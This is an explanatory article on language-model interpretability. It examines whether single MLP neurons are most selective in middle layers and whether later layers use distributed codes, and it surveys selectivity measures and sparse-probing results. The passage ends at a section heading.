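# Where single neurons are most selective in a language model, and whether later layers use distributed codes

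## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It has a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons, whose values change with the text. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such networks work internally, look for neurons whose value tracks something a person could name, such as whether the text is in French, whether it is computer code, or whether a sentence has just ended. Some also study depth, meaning which layers hold the neurons whose meaning is easiest to name.

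According to a common picture, single neurons respond most cleanly to single features in the middle layers, and later layers spread the same information over many neurons. The picture joins three propositions that are better kept apart:

(a) The selectivity of single neurons peaks in the middle layers. Selectivity is roughly how much more strongly a neuron responds to one feature than to everything else.

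(b) After that maximum, many neurons jointly carry the information that single neurons carried before.

(c) The layer of the maximum tells a researcher where in the model the feature is located.

Each can be true without the others. Suppose selectivity for French text peaks in the middle layers. It might decline afterwards because the information is now in a pattern across many neurons, or because the later neurons respond to other things and carry no information about French, singly or jointly. Late layers could also use joint codes without a middle peak, in a model whose most selective neurons are in the first layer. The peak may also not be where the model first computes the feature or where it uses it. A neuron in layer 12 can be the cleanest indicator of French even if layer 5 already contains the same information in a messier form and nothing in the model uses it until layer 20. And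 a peak far from the middle might still be a good guide to where the model computes that feature.

### What happens in one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of *d* numbers called the residual stream, where *d* ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself.

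A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for the word "return" can come to include the fact that the surrounding text is a program. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. The MLP block computes

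$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here *x* is the token's residual-stream vector after a rescaling step. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns it into a longer vector, which has 4*d* numbers in the standard design. The function σ then acts on each number separately, leaving large positive values almost unchanged and pushing large negative ones to nearly zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to *d* numbers. The neurons are the entries of *a*, taken after σ and before $W_{\text{out}}$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neurons" only for these values and "units" or "dimensions" everywhere else. This distinction is worth keeping because some papers also use "neurons" for the coordinates of the residual stream.

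For a single neuron *i*, the equation reduces to $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is one row of $W_{\text{in}}$. The neuron adds $a_i$ times one column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. So every neuron has an input direction, the pattern in the stream that makes it active, and an output direction, the vector it adds when active. Without σ, the two matrices would collapse into one affine map, $Ax + b$, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) explains, and the neurons' values would only be intermediate steps in computing that map.

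*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examines models with about 12,000 to 524,000 neurons each. The MLP blocks hold roughly two thirds of a layer's parameters.

Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, information from one block stays there unless a later block cancels it. A model could therefore identify a text as French in layer 8 and still have that information available in layer 30, even if no neuron in between responds to French. A drop in the selectivity of later neurons could mean that the information is gone, that it has spread over many neurons, or that it remains unchanged in the stream.

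### Why single MLP neurons are a sensible thing to ask about

One can describe a vector with any set of axes. Coordinates along east and north locate a point on a map, and coordinates along northeast and northwest locate it equally well. So before asking what neuron 3,108 responds to, one needs some reason to think its axis differs from an arbitrary direction in the same space.

For MLP neurons, the reason is that the elementwise function σ singles out one set of axes. Without σ, the network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and the axes of the intermediate vector $W_1 x$ are arbitrary. Any rotation *R* of that vector can be undone in the next matrix without changing the output, because $W_2 R^{-1} R W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$. With σ between the matrices, the same rotation can change the output. For example, if σ replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees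 first gives (√2, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons, because the network can then switch each feature on or off, or apply a threshold to it, separately, but it does not guarantee that they will. According to the paper, asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only if there is a privileged basis.

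In theory, the residual stream lacks this property. Blocks read from it and write to it through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. The stream also carries the outputs of many more neurons than it has dimensions. A layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream. Halfway up a 50-layer model, 25 layers have therefore added the outputs of a hundred neurons per dimension, and the neurons in the 25 layers above will take their input from the sum. A single coordinate of the stream is thus unlikely to stand for only one thing.

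In practice those coordinates are not quite arbitrary. If they were, a feature would contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of them, but in large models certain coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out the rescaling step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. Transformers that they trained with random rotations built in performed as well as ordinary ones, so transformers don't seem to need the special axes. They provisionally attribute these axes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored.

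de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much this matters for meaning. They matched units between the residual streams of different models, and the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny but has the same sign in every pair of models. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes. Even the tiny difference is more than *Contravariance Theory* (2026) allows for: that paper's mathematical argument yields privileged axes in the attention and MLP branches and none in the residual stream. It hardly changes the advice to someone studying a model, which is to ask about single neurons inside the MLP and about directions in the stream.

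### Features, and how neurons carry them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and Hume's group considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a person would understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote their paper with the last one in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem for a study of where dedicated neurons occur, because the definition already requires a feature to have a dedicated neuron in some large enough model. Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property that most people would recognise, which lets a researcher name the feature first and then look for neurons. However, the model may use different categories from the researcher's.

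A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The distinction depends on what counts as a single feature. For example, a neuron that is active on both French text and French surnames in English text could be classed as either.

A feature has a dedicated code if one can read it off a single neuron, and a distributed code if one can read it only from many neurons together. Between one neuron and very many there is a range, and a small invented example shows how the lower end of it works. Three neurons respond to seven phrases, with these activations:

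| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| credit card | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| left wing | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| trade union | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| high school | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| real estate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| prime minister | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

None of the three neurons is any use as a detector of "hot dog". Each of them is more active on two other phrases, and someone who looked only at the strongest responses of neuron A would take it for something to do with credit cards and politics. But the sum exceeds 5 for "hot dog" and for nothing else. A later layer that adds up the three values and applies a threshold has a clean signal, which no inspection of the neurons one by one would reveal. (Real models contain such trios, among them one for "social security".)

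The example also involves superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. Its seven phrases share three neurons, which is possible because the features' directions can overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap between features causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear weakly active too.

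The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity is something one observes in neurons and superposition is one explanation of it, although people often use the terms interchangeably. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if one neuron holds the sum of two features and another holds their difference, both are polysemantic, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. Training may also stop at a good solution that happens to mix features, or a network may use one neuron for two features that nearly always occur together. According to the post, superposition probably still accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see.

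Distributed codes can also arise without polysemantic neurons. An informal note from Anthropic on distributed representations calls this composition and contrasts it with superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with three neurons that each respond to only one property (being alive, being female or playing soccer). A researcher would read the compound feature poorly from any one of these neurons but well from all three, as in the table above. So if a feature takes more neurons to read in later layers, as proposition (b) requires, the neurons there have not necessarily become less selective. The feature on the researcher's list may no longer be one that the model represents as a unit.

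A feature has a dedicated code if it can be read from one neuron that responds to nothing else, even if the feature also raises the activation of forty-nine others. Those forty-nine may be redundant or may do something important. The information may therefore be in other neurons too, and removing the dedicated neuron need not remove the feature.

The distinction between local and distributed codes is older than language models. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether brains use local codes (a cell that fires for pictures of Jennifer Aniston), sparse codes (a small subset of cells) or population codes (the pattern across a whole region). Gurnee and colleagues compare these to monosemantic neurons, features in superposition, and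 features that take a full layer to represent, respectively.

Inspecting neurons one at a time misses features stored in a distributed code, so researchers have built tools that look for the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a very large dictionary of features and rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few of them. A transcoder is a sparse learned substitute for a whole MLP block. It maps the block's input to its output through features that each have an input direction and an output direction, so researchers can check whether a feature coincides with a neuron.

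## How a neuron's selectivity is measured and compared between layers

Whether selectivity peaks in the middle layers depends on how researchers score each neuron and how they combine each layer's scores into one number. Most scores are based on the text that makes a neuron fire (its input side), and others on the tokens whose probability it raises or lowers (its output side).

A neuron can be much more selective in the inputs that activate it than in the output tokens it affects, or the reverse. In Pythia, a family of open language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on the punctuation that ends a sentence, and that make most capitalised tokens more likely and most lowercase tokens less likely. A selectivity score based on inputs can therefore peak in a different layer from one based on outputs.

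### Scores for what makes a neuron fire

The simplest score is a neuron's mean activation on text that has the feature minus its mean activation on text that lacks it. A layer whose activations are larger overall will have larger differences, so this score is a poor basis for comparing layers. The class selectivity index removes the problem by dividing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience for image classifiers:

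$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

To compute the index, one runs a labelled test set through the network and averages the neuron's activation for each class. $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class means, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class.

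Because $\mu_{-\max}$ is an average, a neuron that responds strongly to two classes still has a high index. For example, if a neuron responds equally to French and Spanish and to none of eight other languages, its index is (1 − 1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.8. With a hundred languages in total, it would be 0.98. Steady background activity lowers the index. Adding 10 to means of 1 and 0 reduces it from 1 to 0.05, although the gap between the means is the same.

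The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. This is true of the networks of Morcos and colleagues, which set negative values to zero, but many language models use smoother functions whose output can be slightly negative. Class means of 0.10 and −0.05 would give an index of 3. Dead units, which never fire, count as 0, so a layer with many of them has a low average even if the rest are highly selective. A high index also doesn't identify the units that a network depends on. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's index and the damage from ablating it (fixing its value at zero) was only 0.095.

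A unit with a little information about every class gets a low index too, as Morcos and colleagues point out. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much the activation *A* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_y \int p(a,y)\,\log\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}\,da$$

The mutual information between a neuron's activation and a label is zero if the two are independent, and it cannot exceed one bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. A neuron that is reliably inactive on French text scores as high as one that reliably fires on it. A neuron that carries the same information about French, but also about many other things, scores just as high, so high mutual information is not evidence that a neuron is dedicated to one feature.

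The selectivity index and mutual information can change in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues found that units in image classifiers trained with batch normalisation, a rescaling step, had a substantially lower selectivity index but higher mutual information than units in classifiers trained without it. If two layers of a language model differed in this way, which layer ranked as more selective would depend on the measure used.

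Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treat each unit as a ready-made classifier. For each concept they collect 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that do not. They record the unit's highest activation in each sentence and rank the sentences by it. At position *n* in the ranking, precision $P_n$ is the share of sentences so far that contain the concept, and recall $R_n$ is the share of all the concept's sentences found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of one against the other:

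$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

A unit that ranks every positive sentence above every negative one scores 1. A unit that scores above a chosen threshold is called an "expert" for the concept. The score depends only on the order of the sentences, so negative activations and differences of scale do not affect it. But a unit can score 1 even if its lowest activation on a positive sentence is barely above its highest activation on a negative one.

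A random ranking scores roughly the share of positive sentences, so the chance level varies between datasets. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) applies the method to the multilingual model BLOOM, with 1,000 negative sentences and 100 to 1,000 positive ones per concept. The chance level for a concept can therefore be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.5, and an average over concepts combines scores with different chance levels.

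The choice of negative sentences probably matters more. For most of Suau and colleagues' concepts, the positive sentences contain a keyword with a particular meaning and the negative sentences do not contain the keyword. A neuron that detects the word regardless of meaning scores very well on this test, and an early layer can detect the word from the token alone. In their harder "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences contain the same word with a different meaning. In RoBERTa-large, almost all of the easier concepts have a unit with average precision above 0.90, but scores for the homographs vary widely. A layer profile based on the easier concepts may therefore largely show where the model recognises words.

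Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. A *k*-sparse probe may use at most *k* neurons, so with *k* = 1 its performance is a score for a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines precision and recall on held-out text:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

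When F1 is mediocre, precision and recall help explain why. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or that its feature is broader than the label. In the largest Pythia model studied, the neuron that the probe picked for passive verbs fires on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests a feature narrower than the label, such as a "verb" neuron that fires on most verbs but not passive ones.

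For features that belong to a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage before training the probe. Averaging makes a neuron that responds to French nouns look much like one that responds to French in general, so they also recorded the activation on every token for the neurons they examined closely.

Researchers who look for language-specific neurons often use language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each language *k*, let $r^k$ be the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive, and let $\tilde r^k$ be these shares rescaled to add up to 1. Then

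$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde r^k \log \tilde r^k$$

A low LAPE means high selectivity. With seven languages, LAPE is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language and log 7 ≈ 1.95 for a neuron that fires equally often in all seven. Rescaling discards how often the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires only on French tokens has the same LAPE whether it fires on one in ten thousand of them or on all of them. A later version by Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracts a multiple of the highest $r^k$, which gives frequently active neurons lower scores.

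LAPE also discards how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that is always positive but three times as strong on English as on anything else gets the worst possible value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the full distributions of activations, including negative ones. For each pair of languages it computes the overlap

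$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\,p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

where $p^k(v)$ is the density of activation value *v* in language *k*. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. The method then splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible and treats the smaller group as the neuron's own.

The apparent lack of English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B was due to the score used to find them. Replacing the activations of the "English" neurons found by LAPE or its revised version with their averages over other languages did not measurably worsen the model's predictions of English text. Doing the same to the English neurons found by overlap raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, a large increase.

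Llama's MLP blocks are also gated, which makes a neuron's value harder to define. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, and only one, the gate, passes through the nonlinearity. The product can be negative even when the gate is positive, so a score that depends on the sign will differ between the gate and the product. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* mainly measures the gate and reports that the LAPE-type scores are much less effective on the product.

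Some scores use only the inputs that excite a neuron most. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also has a "class selectivity index", but computes it from the labels of the images that activate the neuron most strongly. The paper associates high values with local codes and low values with distributed ones. Such a score can make a polysemantic neuron look almost monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues describe an early neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, yet in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

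### Scores for what a neuron does to the output

At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix compares the residual stream with a vector $u_v$ for each token *v* in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity between that vector and a neuron's output direction, $c_v = \cos(w_{\text{out}}, u_v)$, therefore indicates which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, summarise these similarities by their kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution depends on extreme values. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, so that a bell curve scores zero:

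$$\kappa = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left(\frac{c_v - \bar c}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and $\bar c$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. A high value means the neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. One GPT-2 neuron, for instance, lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The calculation needs only the model's weights.

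Kurtosis measures how few tokens a neuron affects, which is not quite the same as how meaningful its effect is. If a neuron pushes 0.1% of the vocabulary up by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, its excess kurtosis is about 995, compared with −1.24 if it pushes up 30%. The sentence-ending neurons would therefore probably score low, even though their function is easy to describe. Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression, because the fourth power removes the sign.

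This score is also hard to compare between layers because it covers only the direct path from the neuron to the output. A neuron in layer 3 may write a vector that neurons in layer 10 read, in which case the vector's similarity to individual token vectors may be close to noise. Kurtosis may therefore rise with depth because more neurons affect the output directly, without any change in how narrowly they respond to text.

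The GPT-2 study also computes the kurtosis of neurons' values just before the nonlinearity, over 100 million tokens of text. This input-side measure does not involve the vocabulary. It is high for a neuron that is usually quiet and occasionally very active, such as a monosemantic neuron for a rare feature, but it would also be high for a neuron that occasionally fires on ten unrelated things.

### From a layer's neurons to one number

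Suppose that three layers have four neurons each and that a selectivity index gives them these values for one feature:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Best neuron | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Number above 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The middle layer has the most selective single neuron, but the late layer has the highest mean score and the most neurons above 0.3. If the threshold is raised to 0.5, the middle layer has the most neurons above it, because only the neuron scoring 0.8 passes. The participation ratio, which measures how widely the scores are spread across neurons, is lowest in the middle layer. The same measurements can therefore support the claim that selectivity peaks in the middle or the claim that it peaks late, depending on which statistic is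 used.

Published studies use all of these rules. Gurnee and colleagues usually report the best neuron for a feature. Suau and colleagues count a concept as present in a layer if at least one unit passes the threshold. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) averages over the units in each layer and then over layers. The GPT-2 study ranks each neuron against the others in its own layer. These ranks make it easier to compare a group of neurons across layers and models, but they cannot show whether one layer is more selective than another, because the average percentile is the same in every layer.

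Averaging over features can create a peak in the middle layers even when no individual feature peaks there. If one feature scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 in the early, middle and late layers, and another scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The distribution of the layers where individual features peak would reveal the problem.

A researcher can also use the centre of mass instead of the peak. This is the average depth of the layers, with each layer weighted by how far its score rises above the lowest layer's score. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) reports both measures for word properties such as concreteness and emotional tone. For the best-neuron values in the table, the peak is at relative depth 0.67 (layer 2 of 3), but the centre of mass is at 0.75 because the late layer still scores above the early one. If a profile is flat except for a tiny bump, repeating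 the measurement could easily shift the peak but would move the centre of mass less.

### How widely a feature is spread

The participation ratio in the table estimates how many neurons share a feature:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is neuron *i*'s score, which must not be negative. If *n* neurons have equal scores and all others have zero, the ratio is *n*. The strength of the scores makes no difference, which is why the early and late layers both get 4.

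In a real layer, small background scores can dominate the participation ratio. If one neuron among 4,096 scores 0.8 and all the others score 0.02, the ratio is about 3,000, although one neuron scores far higher than the rest. Subtracting a chance level from every score first, and setting negative results to zero, avoids most of this distortion.

A more direct approach is to train *k*-sparse probes for a range of *k* and plot their performance. If one neuron does nearly as well as a hundred, the feature has a dedicated code. If performance keeps rising as *k* increases, the feature is distributed, though the curve cannot distinguish superposition from composition. Gurnee and colleagues ran such probes with *k* from 256 down to 1.

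Part of any rise in F1 comes from using more neurons. In one comparison of selection methods, F1 averaged over models and features in the best layer rose from 0.83 with one neuron to 0.90 with eight under the most exhaustive method. It rose more with randomly chosen neurons, from 0.57 to 0.76, so a steep rise alone is weak evidence of a distributed code.

The two measures also treat duplicate neurons differently. If a layer has ten identical, perfect French neurons, the probe curve is flat from *k* = 1, while the participation ratio is 10. For the three neurons that identify "hot dog" only jointly, the curve rises until *k* = 3 and the ratio is about 3. The curve shows how many neurons are needed to identify the feature, while the ratio shows how many carry a signal about it. Testing proposition (b), that later layers spread the same information over many neurons, requires the curve, because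 a layer with a dedicated code also has a high ratio if it contains many copies of a good neuron.

To reduce computation, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer before training any probe. This shortcut is reasonable for finding dedicated neurons, but it limits what the curve can show about a widely distributed code, because it can discard neurons that are informative only in combination.

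### Control-task selectivity

In work on probes, "selectivity" usually has another meaning. A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself, even if the model does not represent the feature in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can do well only by memorising words. Selectivity is then

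$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Control-task selectivity describes a probe on a set of activations, usually a whole layer, and does not measure how the information is divided among neurons. It can be high in a layer where no single neuron distinguishes French from English, because a simple probe may be able to combine many weak signals. Even when a layer has a perfect French neuron, control-task selectivity can be low if the probe is powerful enough to memorise the random labels as well. A peak in this measure at one layer is therefore not evidence that single neurons are most selective there.

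The control can also distort comparisons between layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff predict human ratings of words from the residual stream and measure success by $R^2$, the share of variation that the probe explains on words it has not seen. As a control, they shuffle the ratings and subtract the resulting $R^2$ from the real one. On unseen words, a probe trained on shuffled ratings does worse than guessing the average, so its $R^2$ is negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, and subtracting it raises the score. If two layers had the same real $R^2$ of 0.40 but shuffled values of −0.05 and −0.30, their scores would be 0.45 and 0.70, with the higher score going to the layer where the probe overfits more.

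Which layers rank best depends on the measure. In the five encoder models tested (which, like BERT, read text in both directions), the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by raw $R^2$ but only 7% by selectivity.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* defines selectivity differently, as the increase in loss on the target languages after an intervention on a set of neurons, divided by the increase on the other languages. This ratio measures how specific the damage is, which depends on how the neurons affect the model's output as well as on what makes them fire.

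### Good rankings and good classifiers

To find the neurons that matter for a feature, researchers often train a probe on a whole layer, rank neurons by the size of their weights, and train a second probe on the top few. If the second probe is accurate, they conclude that the ranking was good. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022), Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. The second probe can do well on badly chosen neurons if it is a strong classifier, or poorly on the right ones if it is a weak one. The figure of 0.76 for eight random neurons shows how much a classifier can extract without any ranking.

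One remedy is to use the same classifier with every ranking. Gurnee and colleagues did this, and the best ranking still depended on the number of neurons. When they chose one neuron, ranking by the weights of a whole-layer probe did worse than every method except random choice, with a mean F1 of 0.818 against 0.832 for ranking by mean difference. With eight neurons it did best, at 0.906 against 0.890. This is probably because a probe's weights reflect what each neuron adds to the others, so a neuron that duplicates another can get a small weight even if it is an excellent indicator by itself.

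The differences are small, but they could distort a comparison of layers. If late layers contain more duplicate neurons than middle layers, ranking neurons by probe weights could make the late ones look less selective than they are. For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that searches for the provably best set of neurons, but it often reached its one-minute time limit before proving that its set was the best.

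### Controls for comparing layers

If a layer carries a lot of information about French, almost any direction in it will be a fair indicator of French, and so will some neurons. To test whether neurons are better indicators than random directions, one can multiply the activations by a random matrix and score the resulting directions in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues did this for compound words in four early layers of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The 50 best neurons were better indicators than the 50 best random directions. Plotting this difference for each layer would be more informative about neurons than plotting their raw scores, which also depend on how much information each layer carries.

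An untrained network provides another baseline, since any pattern across its layers comes from the architecture or the method. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks to check their finding that larger models have more "Rosetta Neurons", which respond alike in independently trained models. The increase might have occurred simply because larger models have more neurons to match. But when they applied the same procedure to untrained networks of increasing size, they found few matches and no trend.

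The number of neurons in a layer matters most when the layer's score is that of its best neuron. If scores were drawn at random from a bell curve, the best of a thousand neurons would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten thousand would be 3.9 above. The MLP blocks within one model usually have the same width, so this mainly affects comparisons between models or between types of layer. Suau and colleagues, for example, score units in both the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2, where some layers have three or four times as many units as others. When methods select different numbers of neurons, it also helps to match the numbers, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* does when it compares its selectivity scores with those of the LAPE-type methods.

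Choosing neurons on one sample of text and scoring them on another removes most of the effect of chance, because a neuron that scored well by luck will usually score worse on new text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* selects neurons on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language and tests them on other Wikipedia text and on a separate translation data set. The translation test also guards against neurons that respond to the style of an encyclopedia rather than to the language.

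Testing a neuron on held-out text from the same source does not reveal how it responds to things that are rare in that source. Its F1 also depends on how common the feature is in the test set. If a neuron fires on 95% of tokens with a feature and 1% of all others, its F1 is 0.97 when half the tokens have the feature. In ordinary text where one token in a thousand has it, false positives outnumber true positives by more than ten to one, and the F1 is 0.16. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

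Testing neurons on a narrow set of negative examples may inflate their measured selectivity more in some layers than in others. For compound words such as "prime factors", the negative examples contained only one of the two words, and many early neurons distinguished the compound from these examples almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Comparing layers by their best neuron on the narrow test would therefore overstate how selective the early layers are.

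## Sparse probing: shared neurons in early layers, dedicated neurons in the middle

The best-known direct evidence on how neurons differ with depth comes from the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues. They started from the observation by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, that large models have a rough layout in which early layers join tokens into words and phrases, middle layers hold abstract features, and late layers turn concepts back into tokens.

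### The earlier picture

Elhage and colleagues arrived at this layout while trying to build models that are easier to interpret. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The usual nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but with SoLU the neurons in a layer suppress one another. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while every entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. SoLU therefore weakens a signal on one neuron less than a signal spread over four, which should make features more likely to get their own neurons.

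On a quick look, SoLU neurons were easier to interpret than neurons in ordinary models. Evaluators (some of the researchers themselves) read about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron and had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with about 35% of neurons in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the success rates were 42% and 33%.

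The layout came from browsing the neurons of SoLU models with 16 to 64 layers. One early neuron fires on the token "ing" when it completes "Trending", and three others fire on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron fires on numbers only when they count people. A neuron in the last layer fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece.

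These observations describe what kind of feature occurs at each depth. They don't imply that late features need more neurons, and the "stragglers" neuron is as easy to name as the "Trending" one. They therefore don't support proposition (b), that later layers spread information over many neurons. The name "detokenization" doesn't support it either. Elhage and colleagues gave that name to the early joining of tokens, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later used it for the first of four proposed stages of inference.

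Elhage and colleagues called the layout "very preliminary", and it comes from models designed to have interpretable neurons. In ordinary models, they had made almost no progress understanding early MLP neurons. SoLU may also hide features. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, so the researchers added a rescaling step after it. This restored performance, but it also amplifies weak, widely spread signals that SoLU has suppressed. The researchers inspected neurons before the rescaling, where such signals are easy to miss. They also later lost confidence in their quick test because it relied only on each neuron's strongest activations.

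### What the probes tested

Gurnee and colleagues used seven ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons each, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384 each. All seven trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them are unlikely to come from the data.

The researchers assembled ten collections of features, which gave over 100 yes-or-no questions. Some features describe a whole passage, such as which of nine European languages or nine programming languages it is in, or whether it comes from a patent or a scientific paper. Others describe a single token, such as its part of speech, its role in the sentence, its capitalisation or its place in a mathematical formula. The features also include facts about people named in the text, such as their occupation and whether they are alive.

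Each combination of model, layer and feature has its own *k*-sparse probes. A probe is first trained on many neurons, then repeatedly retrained on only those with the largest weights until one neuron remains. The same *k* is a larger fraction of a layer in a smaller model. For example, 256 neurons are an eighth of a layer in the smallest Pythia model and a sixty-fourth in the largest.

### Shared neurons for compound words

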